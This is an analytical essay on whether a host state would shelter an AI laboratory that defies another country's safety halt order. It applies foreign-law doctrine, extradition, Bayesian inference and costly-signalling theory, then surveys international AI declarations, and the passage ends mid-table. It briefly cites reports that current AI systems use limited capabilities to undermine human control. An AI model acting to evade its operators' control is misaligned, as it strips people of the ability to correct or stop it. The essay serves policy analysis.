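# How host states would read a foreign order to halt an AI project, and whether they would shelter it

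## Halt orders, host states and the question of motive

A halt order is a government's legally binding instruction to stop developing or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system on the grounds that it is dangerous. A government can enforce the order only as far as its own power extends, but AI laboratories can in principle work in many countries. A laboratory that objects to an order may therefore look for another government that will let it carry on. That government's answer depends partly on whether it sees the order as a warning about a real hazard or as an attempt by the first country to protect a commercial or military lead.

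Suppose a laboratory is three months into a training run, the long computation in which a new model learns from data. Officials of the country where it operates (the issuing state) conclude that the finished model could escape human control, and they order the run to stop. The laboratory's leaders disagree and ask the government of a second country (the host state) for permission to finish the run there. They offer forty researchers and a copy of the half-trained model, and they need chips, electricity and residence permits. If the laboratory moves without the issuing state's consent, it becomes a defector, meaning a laboratory or team that leaves the issuing state's reach to continue work that the state told it to stop. The host may have only weeks to answer, and the laboratory and the issuing state, which each want a particular answer, hold most of the relevant evidence.

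Here, a state's beliefs are those of its governing elite, meaning the leaders, officials and close advisers who would decide whether to shelter the project.

### What the order would be meant to prevent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and lawyers have found the boundary hard to draw. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such systems, tied the term to capabilities that could cause severe harm. It acknowledged that a regulator would then have to estimate whether a model is dangerous before knowing whether the rules cover it. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, which a regulator might identify by asking whether a model uses more computing power in training than any system already on the market. The choice matters to a host state because a halt order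 rests on a finding that a half-trained model is dangerous, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the rough size of a training run.

Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for severe cases: AI systems must have capabilities that could seriously undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that people may also lose control by passively ceding it or by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. It reports that today's systems use limited control-undermining capabilities in certain scenarios, but that these findings concern separate component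 capabilities and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is. A halt order issued on this evidence would therefore rest on a forecast, which a foreign government could reject without denying any established fact.

The basic argument for a government to stop a project on the strength of a forecast is that safety research may need longer than the interval between one generation of AI systems and the next. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) makes this argument and adds that a society with no means of slowing down would then have no defence. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, also warns that restraint can concentrate power, provoke a backlash, or cede ground to authoritarian regimes.

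The same essay gives a technical reason for an issuing state to worry about even a single defector. Governments can monitor chips more easily than research into algorithms, and as algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes a halt can produce more capable systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its most important open questions how governments can monitor the computing power they already know about for violations of a halt. Monitoring computing power on another state's territory would arguably be harder.

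### Danger and sincerity

The host has to judge whether the project is dangerous and whether the issuing state believes it is, two questions that are easily confused. An order is sincere if the issuing state gives it because it believes the project is dangerous, whether or not that belief is correct. Disguised protectionism is a restriction that a government justifies on safety grounds but whose real aim is commercial or strategic advantage. Either answer to the first question can occur with either answer to the second, so there are four cases.

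| | The issuing state believes the project is dangerous | The issuing state does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **The project is dangerous** | Sincere and correct order. A host that accepts the project takes in the danger. | Disguised protectionism that happens to stop a real hazard. A host that sees through the motive and accepts the project still takes in the danger. |
| **The project is not dangerous** | Sincere but mistaken order. A host that accepts gains a valuable project, and a quarrel with a government acting in good faith. | Disguised protectionism with no hazard behind it. A host that accepts gains a valuable project and defeats the manoeuvre. |

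A suspicious government is most likely to overlook the top right-hand cell. A pretext is evidence about a rival's motives and only indirectly about the model, but officials who catch a rival using one will be tempted to conclude that the project is safe. Even when the stated reason is false, the order may be one that a better-informed state would have issued in good faith.

The sincere but mistaken order deserves as much attention, because experts disagree so much that a government can read the research in good faith, fear the worst and be wrong. A host that treats sincerity as proof of danger would then turn away a harmless project. It would also have no reason to look for bad faith, so only technical evidence about the model could reveal the error, not the usual signs of protectionism, such as a favoured competitor or a convenient exemption. In practice a host would assign a probability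 to each of the four cases rather than pick one.

### Commercial protection and strategic containment

A state that halts a laboratory on its own soil seems to weaken its own lead in AI, which makes protectionism an odd motive to suspect unless the halt would mainly hurt others. That can happen if the laboratory has foreign owners or customers, plans to publish its model for anyone to download, or competes with a domestic firm that has better political connections.

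A government may issue such an order out of commercial protectionism, to direct sales, jobs or market share to a company it favours. It may instead be pursuing strategic containment, in which case it wants to keep a capability out of a rival state's hands and will accept commercial losses to do so. A containment motive suggests to the host that the issuing state thinks the system is very powerful. A commercial motive is almost no evidence of the system's power, since governments also protect makers of ordinary goods such as steel and cheese.

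*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three doctrines. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. The extinction doctrine holds that humanity will probably lose control of such a system and be destroyed or permanently disempowered. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the existing order. The dominance and extinction doctrines agree about the pace and power of AI but disagree about whether its operators can keep it under control.

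An official who holds the extinction doctrine would want a dangerous project stopped wherever it is, and the harm would fall on the host as much as on anyone. An official who holds the dominance doctrine fears that the wrong people will control the same machine. If a host concludes that this second fear motivated an order, the order makes the project more attractive, because the host would gain the capability that the issuing state wants to withhold. Officials who hold the replacement doctrine would probably see an ordinary trade dispute.

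Governments rarely have only one motive. In June 2026, after the United States restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, a White House spokesman cited both national security concerns shared with allies and the president's commitment to "America's technological dominance" in a single statement, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Both motives may be genuine. The useful test for a host is then whether the issuing state would have given the same order if it had stood to gain nothing from it, though the host cannot settle that from a spokesman's statement.

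### Why the host is free to choose

General international practice does not oblige the host's courts to carry out a foreign halt order. Courts in one country generally do not enforce another country's public law, meaning the law through which a state taxes, punishes or otherwise uses powers that private persons lack. The UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP (in special administration) and others* (2023) cites the leading English textbook for the view that the rule against enforcing foreign penal and revenue laws is "almost universal". English law also applies the rule to other public law. The judges based the rule on sovereignty, because enforcing such a law would extend one state's power into another state's territory. Conventus Law (2021) lists Canada, South Africa and Ireland among the other common law systems with a rule of this kind.

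The rule also blocks indirect enforcement, where the foreign state sues on another legal ground but the claim would in substance enforce its law abroad. English courts ask whether the claimant is asserting a sovereign right. When Equatorial Guinea and its president sued in England over a failed coup, the Court of Appeal refused to hear claims meant to protect the country's national security interests. A suit to enforce a halt order would probably face the same objection.

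The Danish tax authority fared better in the 2023 case, in which it sought to recover about £1.44 billion that it said fraudsters had tricked it into paying as tax refunds. The UK Supreme Court let the claim proceed because any private victim of fraud could have brought it. By the same reasoning, an issuing state could probably sue a defector who had carried off government-owned chips, because it would be suing as their owner rather than to enforce the halt order.

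The non-enforcement rule has exceptions. States can agree by treaty to enforce each other's laws, and a court may recognise a foreign law without enforcing it when the law bears on another dispute. Judges may also dislike the rule when a friendly country's safety is at stake. In 1988 Britain tried to stop New Zealand newspapers from publishing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a retired secret service officer. In *Attorney-General for the United Kingdom v Wellington Newspapers Ltd*, Sir Robin Cooke accepted that a residual category of public laws existed but thought it "anachronistic" for courts to deny themselves the power to protect a friendly state's security. A court that shared his view might well help an ally stop an AI project. The host's government can also close the laboratory under its own law, so the rule leaves the host free to shelter the project or stop it.

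The issuing state may instead ask the host to extradite the people involved. The usual obstacle is dual criminality, the requirement that the act be a crime in both states. The UN General Assembly's *Model Treaty on Extradition* (1990), a template for agreements between countries, limits extradition to offences punishable by imprisonment in both states, with a suggested maximum sentence of at least one or two years. If the host has no law against training the forbidden model, defying the order would generally not qualify on its own.

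This gives defectors only limited protection. The United States sought the extradition from Canada of Meng Wanzhou, chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, in a case that arose from US sanctions against Iran. Canada had no equivalent sanctions at the time, but Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes still ruled against Meng on dual criminality (Lim, 2020, *Canadian Judge Dismisses Meng Wanzhou's Application to End Extradition Hearings*). Holmes held that the alleged conduct would amount to fraud in Canada, an offence whose potential scope she called vast (Peters & Peters, 2020, *Canadian court rules charges against Meng Wanzhou pass 'double criminality' test*). Prosecutors in the hypothetical case would likewise look for an offence that the host state also recognises. Researchers who falsely told inspectors that the run had stopped, or who copied their employer's files, would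 be far more exposed than those who resigned openly and took nothing.

### Whether a project could get out

A host's legal freedom to accept a project matters little if the project cannot leave its home country. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the US president could use existing powers to block a departure without asking Congress. Moving controlled chips abroad counts as an export, which the president can forbid. Emergency economic legislation allows the government to freeze assets and stop transactions that involve a foreign interest. Smugglers typically move chips in batches of a few thousand, whereas a frontier company would need to move millions. Once abroad, the company would also lose access to US investors and practically every large international bank. The essay concedes that individuals could probably leave with their own money,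 but argues that the knowledge in their heads would not keep them competitive.

The argument is persuasive for a whole American company. It is weaker for a small team whose host already owns a large stock of chips, and weaker still if the state issuing the order has less control over the chip supply chain. Such arrangements may also be becoming harder to make. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centers abroad. A ban would leave defectors with fewer places to go and give foreign governments another reason to suspect that the next American safety order had an industrial purpose.

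### What states have done so far

As of early December 2026, no state is known to have sheltered a frontier AI project that defied a halt order. The available evidence is indirect and consists of official statements about AI risk, reactions to earlier restrictions, and a few cases in which a government courted or pursued an AI company across a border.

Austria came closest to offering shelter. In late June 2026 its government wrote to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, proposing that the European Union consider hosting Anthropic (The News International, *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty*, 2026). Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026) and Stanciuc's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) both present the letter as a response to the American limits on foreign access.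 But Anthropic said it was complying with the US order, although it disagreed with it, the German broadcaster DW reported. Austria wanted Europeans to keep their access to advanced models, which a government can want without having formed any view on whether the models are safe.

Britain had also tried to attract Anthropic earlier in the year. Officials worked on proposals for a larger London office and a second stock listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The approach shows that Britain was interested in a laboratory at odds with its home government. It shows very little about how Britain would treat a safety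 order, because in this dispute the company was the one insisting on limits.

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, remained within China's reach after moving its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus. Chinese authorities opened a review on the ground that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology, and reportedly barred its two co-founders from leaving China, according to Fortune (2026). In April 2026 China's top planning agency prohibited the acquisition, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). The case bears only indirectly on halt orders, because Beijing was apparently concerned about technology transfer and nobody had ordered Manus to halt anything on grounds of danger.

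## How a host would infer danger and motive from an order

When officials in the host state learn of the order, they will already have opinions of the project and of the government that issued the order. The order gives them a reason to revise both. If they express their beliefs as probabilities, they can calculate the size of each revision with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

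Any such numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a halt order, and few cabinets would calculate this way. But working through an example shows which beliefs affect the decision.

### From an order to a probability of danger

Let p be the host's probability, before it hears of any order, that the project is dangerous. Let s be the host's trust in the issuing state, meaning its probability that the state is sincere. In the simplest form of the model, p and s are independent, so learning more about the project's dangers would not by itself change the host's trust in the issuing state.

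A sincere state halts a dangerous project with probability a and a safe one with probability b, which is its rate of false alarms. An insincere state halts a project with probability c whether or not the project is dangerous. A dangerous project therefore receives an order with probability sa + (1 − s)c, and a safe project with probability sb + (1 − s)c. On learning of the order, the host should multiply its odds of danger by the ratio of these two probabilities:

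(sa + (1 − s)c) / (sb + (1 − s)c)

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. If the host trusts the issuing state completely, the ratio is a/b. If it has no trust at all, the ratio is 1, and the host should keep its previous belief.

Suppose that a is 0.8, b is 0.1 and c is 0.4. A sincere government then stops four dangerous projects in five and wrongly stops one safe project in ten, while an insincere government finds a pretext in two cases out of five. Suppose also that a distrustful host sets s at 0.3 and sees a 5% chance that a project is dangerous. For 10,000 imaginary projects, 500 of them dangerous, the host would expect the following numbers of orders.

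| | Orders from sincere states | Orders from insincere states | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous projects** | 120 | 140 | 260 |
| **Safe projects** | 285 | 2,660 | 2,945 |
| **All projects** | 405 | 2,800 | 3,205 |

Of the 3,205 orders, 260 target dangerous projects, so the host should now put the probability of danger at 8.1%. A host that started from the same 5% but had trust of 0.9 would arrive at 23.5%.

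If a leaked memorandum later proves that the issuing state was insincere, only the middle column of the table still applies. In that column, 140 of the 2,800 orders (5%) are against dangerous projects, so the host should return to its original estimate and go no lower. If the host became certain that the issuing state was sincere, it should raise its estimate to about 30%.

### The shelter threshold

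Whether the host should shelter the project depends on what it would gain as well as on the probability of danger. In the simplest model, it shelters the project if the benefit, minus the penalties other states would impose, exceeds the probability of danger multiplied by the loss a dangerous project would cause. If the benefit is 20, the penalties 5 and the loss 100, in arbitrary units, the host shelters the project when it puts the probability of danger below 15%.

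| Probability of danger before the order | After the order, with trust of 0.9 | After the order, with trust of 0.3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6% | 1.7% | Shelters in both cases |
| 5% | 23.5% | 8.1% | Refuses with high trust, shelters with low trust |
| 30% | 71% | 42% | Refuses in both cases |

A host's trust in the issuing state affects its decision only when its initial estimate of the danger is moderate. It will shelter the project if it thinks the danger is remote, even when it trusts the government that ordered the halt, and it will refuse if it already thinks the danger is high, even when it suspects that government of cheating. With these two levels of trust, trust changes the outcome only for initial estimates between about 2.9% and 9.5%. If trust could range from none to complete, the range would widen to between about 2.2% and 15%. A host that starts at 5% switches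 from sheltering the project to refusing it when its trust rises above roughly 0.67.

These limits depend heavily on the size of the loss. A host that took human extinction seriously might set the loss at 1,000 instead of 100. Its threshold would then fall to 1.5%, and it would refuse in all six cases, including the one where it thinks the danger unlikely and the issuing state dishonest. Two governments could therefore agree on every probability and still decide differently, if one thinks an AI accident would be like a bad industrial disaster and the other thinks it would destroy the country.

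The rate of false alarms, b, also matters, and it is separate from honesty. Suppose the host has trust of 0.9 but thinks the issuing state is easily alarmed, and so sets b at 0.4. An order then raises the host's estimate of danger from 5% to only about 9%, and it shelters the project. In this example, a reputation for sincere alarmism affects the decision almost as much as a reputation for bad faith. Experts disagree widely about loss-of-control risk, so a foreign government could reasonably consider an issuing state alarmist even if it otherwise likes that state.

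### Why doubt about danger turns into suspicion of motive

The order should also change the host's trust in the issuing state. In the first table, sincere states issued 405 of the 3,205 orders, so the distrustful host's trust falls from 30% to 12.6%, even though the host has learned only that the state gave the order.

The fall occurs because the host expects sincere states to issue few orders. If only 5% of projects are dangerous, a sincere state halts 13.5% of all projects, counting both its correct orders and its false alarms. An insincere state halts 40%. An order is then about three times as likely to come from an insincere state as from a sincere one. In general, trust after the order equals

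s(pa + (1 − p)b) / [s(pa + (1 − p)b) + (1 − s)c]

and it rises only if pa + (1 − p)b is greater than c. With the numbers above, p must exceed 3/7, or about 43%. Every host that thinks the project less dangerous than that will trust the issuing state less after the order than before. A host with trust of 0.9 and an initial estimate of 5% falls to about 0.75.

Disbelief in the danger is thus enough to make a host read the order as protectionist, even without evidence of a commercial or strategic motive. If two hosts each start with trust of 0.3 and receive the same order, the one that puts the danger at 1% ends with trust of about 0.10, and the one that puts it at 60% ends with about 0.36. A foreign ministry that calls an order protectionist may have good information about the issuing state's motives, or it may simply think the danger far-fetched and infer the motive from that. Proof of good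 faith might win over a ministry that doubted the motive, but it would do little to persuade one that put the danger at 1%, since even complete trust would raise that estimate only to 7.5%, well below the threshold.

Suspicion can also accumulate across orders. If the host regards sincerity as a lasting trait of a government, its trust in that government will be about 0.13 when the next order arrives. If the host initially thinks a second project is 5% likely to be dangerous, as it did with the first, the new order would raise that estimate only to about 6%. A state that issues orders early and often on weak evidence could lose its credibility before the case that matters most, even if it believed every warning it gave.

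All of this depends on c, how often insincere governments would use safety as a pretext. If they did so in fewer than 13.5% of cases, an order would raise the same sceptical host's trust.

### Costly signals

An issuing state could lower c by making its order a costly signal, which is an action too burdensome for an insincere party to copy and therefore evidence of sincerity. Suppose the burden led insincere governments to issue an order in only 5% of cases, while sincere governments behaved as before. The distrustful host that began at 5% would raise its estimate of danger to about 18% instead of 8%, and would refuse the project. Its trust would rise from 0.3 to about 0.54. The decision changes once c falls below about 8.5%.

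Much of the theory comes from work on how states threaten one another. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by creating audience costs, which are penalties the public at home would impose on a leader who failed to follow through. A government ordering a halt would sink costs if it compensated the laboratory for its lost training run. It could tie its hands by promising its voters to apply the same limit to its favourite companies, but only if voters cared enough to punish it for breaking that promise.

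Fearon analyses each method as a game and looks for equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. In these equilibria, leaders never bluff with either type of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although being able to do so creates a greater initial risk of war. Fearon notes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the games does not seem to apply in every real case.

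Fearon's theory describes leaders who want to show how strongly they care about an outcome, so it needs some adjustment for a halt order, where the issuing state wants to show why it cares. Spending heavily to enforce a halt shows that a government wants the project stopped. But a government seeking strategic containment may want that just as much and be willing to spend as much, in which case the spending would not change c. A signal of motive has to be harder for an insincere government to send than for a sincere one. The most informative signal is arguably giving up the advantage that the host suspects the issuing state of seeking, because a sincere government can do that and still get what it wants.

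In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's two types of costly signal and tests all four in experiments. Each could improve credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs could do so even when they were low. The experiments did not involve AI policy, but if that result carried over to halt orders, a state issuing one might be believed without making a large sacrifice.

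Plain statements may also carry some information. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) uses a model of crisis bargaining to show that adversaries' diplomatic statements can change perceptions of their intentions even when they are "cheap talk". In the model, threatened states often respond to signs of hostility by seeking new allies, building arms or striking first, so a hostile statement carries risk for the state that makes it. By analogy, a government that publicly calls a model dangerous might alarm its own citizens and unsettle its allies, so a host could take the statement as weak evidence that the government believes it. Trager also finds that war can occur because resolved states decline to communicate their intentions even though they could. Similarly, an issuing state that classified all its reasons might lose a host's cooperation.

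Individuals can also make a warning more credible by giving something up. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, recalls a closed meeting in San Francisco at which senior developers and safety researchers warned that development might have to slow down. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thought the concern was genuine but also thought it fair to ask whether warnings from companies leading the race served their competitive interests. She found the matter harder to dismiss after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. People who give up well-paid jobs have less to gain from a pretext than their employers do. A laboratory that leaves its home country to continue a project also makes a sacrifice, but this mostly shows that its leaders think the project is valuable,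 and they could still be wrong about its safety.

### Judging a proposal by its author

Real officials would probably depart from the model in fairly predictable ways. One likely departure is what psychologists call reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, who introduced the idea, treated it in 1991 as an obstacle to settling disputes, since each side may reject terms simply because the other seems to favour them.

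In an early experiment in the 1980s, Stillinger and her colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a proposal for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons, varying only who was said to have written it. When the proposal was attributed to President Ronald Reagan, 90% of respondents thought it favourable to the United States or even-handed. The figure was 80% when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts and 44% when it was attributed to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Compared with the neutral analysts, attribution to an opponent lowered the figure by 36 percentage points, while attribution to the respondents' own president raised it by 10.

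The effect also appears in a conflict where people knew the subject far better. *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies. In one, Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli government peace plan less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side. Arabs and hawkish Jews also saw a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the time as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but dovish Jews did not. Suspicion therefore depended on political camp as well as nationality, and ministers in a single host government might split over the same order in a similar way.

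The third study examined whether people interpret the terms of a proposal differently depending on its author. A host state could easily read a halt order that way. It might see a clause requiring the laboratory to deposit its half-trained model with a regulator as a sensible precaution if a friendly state wrote it, and as confiscation if a rival did.

Some of this behaviour is rational. An American pedestrian who knew little about missiles had reason to fear that Gorbachev had spotted an advantage that was not obvious from the summary. The model allows for the same caution through s, since a host should learn less from an order when it distrusts the issuing state. But that does not explain every result. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes another experiment, in which students imagined that they had done unpaid research for a professor, who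 might reward them with $900 or with credit as a co-author. Students who heard that the professor had offered one of these rewards valued the other more, even though the offer gave them no new information about what either was worth.

A host would clearly depart from the model if it discounted evidence it could check for itself. If the issuing state attached test results and the host's engineers reproduced them on the laboratory's copy of the AI model, the sender's identity should no longer matter. Officials who still discounted the results because a rival sent them would be counting their distrust twice. How often ministers would do this is uncertain, because the experiments tested people's opinions of compromise proposals and a halt order offers the host no compromise.

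### How leaders read intentions

Research on actual governments suggests something similar. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) compares three accounts of how states work out what their adversaries want. In the first, observers look at actions that require a sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they look at changes in military capability. In the third, Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis, leaders notice the signals that fit their expectations and theories, and give extra weight to vivid personal impressions, even when the signals require no sacrifice from the sender. Yarhi-Milo tested the three accounts against interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how Britain read Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations read the Soviet Union. The selective attention thesis fitted the evidence best.

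President Jimmy Carter and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, drew opposite conclusions from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, even though it was a very costly action. Carter took it as proof that the Soviet leaders could not be trusted, while Vance considered it an aberration with a mainly defensive motive. The Soviets made things worse by claiming that the Afghan government had asked for help, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. A halt order with an implausible technical justification might similarly do more damage than one with no public justification.

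Ronald Reagan moved in the other direction. He regarded Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987, and changed his mind as Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed far-reaching political reforms. These actions required sacrifices, and they had roughly the effect that signalling theory predicts. But Reagan also repeatedly cited his four summit meetings with Gorbachev, whom he came to consider a friend. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, relied on personal impressions and instincts once the meetings had begun.

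American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet intentions in the late 1970s, but they all based their judgments on Soviet military strength and made almost no use of the behaviour that impressed the politicians. Yarhi-Milo attributes this to the expertise agencies gain by spending most of their effort counting weapons. Leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo.

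A host's intelligence service would perhaps count the issuing state's chips and data centers, and infer its motives from the size of its lead. The minister, however, would meet the laboratory's founders, who could explain the project in person and answer questions with obvious conviction. The issuing state's case might arrive as a technical annex that only a few officials could read. If vivid impressions influence leaders as much as Yarhi-Milo finds, the laboratory would have an advantage regardless of the merits. The issuing state could reduce that advantage by sending a head of government, or a scientist whom the host's leaders already knew.

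Yarhi-Milo expects some leaders not to change their beliefs at all in response to a costly signal. They may decide that a reassuring act is a trick, or that the other side acted from domestic or economic need. This differs from Bayesian learning, in which people with the same starting beliefs and uncertainty should respond alike to the same costly signal, and evidence against a belief should always weaken it at least slightly. Leaders also differ over which actions are informative, a point she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. One official may think that a government which halts a domestic company must be sincere, while a colleague may think its leader is retaliating against a political opponent.

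Costly signals work on average. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment with decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and found that sinking costs and tying hands both affected how leaders and the public judged another party's resolve. The leaders varied significantly in how credible they found the signals, and their foreign policy dispositions explained this variation, rather than their military or political experience. An issuing state might therefore need to know who is in the host's governing elite before it could predict how they would respond to a costly signal.

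This evidence is limited because all three of Yarhi-Milo's historical cases concern Western democracies judging undemocratic adversaries. Other governments' archives are too thin for the same work. She also leaves open whether the leaders judged correctly. None of the cases shows a non-Western government, or an ally, deciding whether to believe Washington. Some governments do suspect American motives. Yarhi-Milo cites a report from the early 2010s, well before the present contest over AI, that Beijing regarded then-recent American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth."

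### Complications

The assumption that p and s are independent is convenient but probably false. Most governments cannot assess a frontier model themselves, so they depend on foreign scientists, many of whom work in the countries most likely to issue a halt order. A government that distrusts those countries may also distrust their scientists, and so start with a low estimate of the danger. Trust would then have much of its effect before any order arrived, and the claim that it decides only the middle case would understate its influence.

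Whether an insincere state orders a halt may also depend on how dangerous the project is. Powerful systems are a greater threat to a rival's lead and may be harder to control, so a state that wants to contain others might halt dangerous projects more often than safe ones. If it halted 60% of the dangerous projects and 40% of the safe ones, its orders would be evidence of danger even to a host that had no trust in it, and would raise the host's estimate of the probability that a project is dangerous from 5% to about 7%. An insincere state might instead leave the most dangerous projects alone because it wanted their results for itself, and its orders would then be weak evidence of safety.

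Harm from a dangerous AI system could spread across many countries, and a host that cared only about its own citizens might count only part of the loss. If it counted half, its threshold would rise from 15% to 30%, and the trusting host that arrived at 23.5% would now accept the project. The threshold also rises if the host expects another country to accept the project anyway, because refusing would then forfeit the benefit without removing the danger. Wagman similarly argues that restraint by the United States and China is rational only if each is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. If several possible hosts agreed to respect an order, each would find it easier to do so.

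Nor does the benefit stay fixed, since an order that looks like strategic containment makes the project more attractive.

Finally, the host can gather its own evidence. Suppose its engineers have a test that flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A positive result would raise the distrustful host's estimate of the danger from 8.1% to about 38%, and it would refuse to shelter the project. A negative result would lower the trusting host's estimate from 23.5% to about 9%, and it would shelter the project. A moderately good test could thus reverse either decision. But the host may have only weeks to run it, on a half-trained model supplied by the laboratory itself.

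## What international declarations say about frontier AI risk

A host state's decision would partly depend on its initial estimate of the danger, but governments do not publish these estimates. The nearest public record is six declarations that governments agreed between November 2023 and September 2026, and both sides in a dispute over a halt order would quote from them. Four came from the AI summits in England, South Korea, France and India, and two came from BRICS, a group of eleven emerging economies including Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

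### Who signed

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later. A smaller group backed a separate document at the same summit, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but does not include China, India or Brazil.

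The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul in May 2024. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) also includes a longer ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU signed the next day. China, Brazil and Ireland had signed at Bletchley but are not on the ministers' list, which includes no explanation for their absence.

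The published text of the AI Action Summit (2025), held in Paris in February 2025, listed 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries, so three had probably joined late. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign. A British government spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

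BRICS leaders met in Rio de Janeiro on 6 and 7 July 2025 (BRICS, *Rio de Janeiro Declaration*, 2025) and issued a separate statement on AI governance. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries rather than full members, also endorsed the statement, D'Auria reported for the Brazilian presidency.

Published counts of signatories to the declaration from the New Delhi AI Impact Summit of February 2026 differ because governments went on signing after the summit closed. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 on 21 February, and Telangana Today's *Declaration on AI Impact* reported 91 by 24 February. Both counts include international organisations, so headlines about "88 countries" overstate the number of states. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists China, the EU, the United States and the UK among the signatories;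 the last two had refused to sign in Paris. A revised draft sent to EU governments on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), emphasises national sovereignty, as does the adopted version summarised in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

BRICS leaders met in the same city in September 2026 and adopted a general declaration with passages on AI. Xinhua's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) highlights their statement that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and development. El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) reproduces their commitment to sovereign equality, and Hindustan Times' *Terror, tariffs and AI* (2026) reports their concern about unilateral tariff and non-tariff measures that conflict with World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The passages on sovereignty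 and trade are general, but a foreign ministry could easily apply them to AI. MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, complains that the leaders recognised AI risks but offered no restraint on frontier development.

| Text | Signatories | Catastrophic or loss-of-control risk | Sovereignty | Access and development | Trade or technology restrictions |
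|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand later | "serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "unintended issues of control" | "approaches may differ based on national circumstances" | "help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building" | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU; China, Brazil and Ireland absent | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | "in our respective jurisdictions" | "benefits of AI should be shared equitably" | None |
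| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission at first; 61 countries two days later; US and UK declined | None; names only "risks of AI to information integrity" | "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies" | "Promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides" | "avoiding market concentration"; nothing on export limits |
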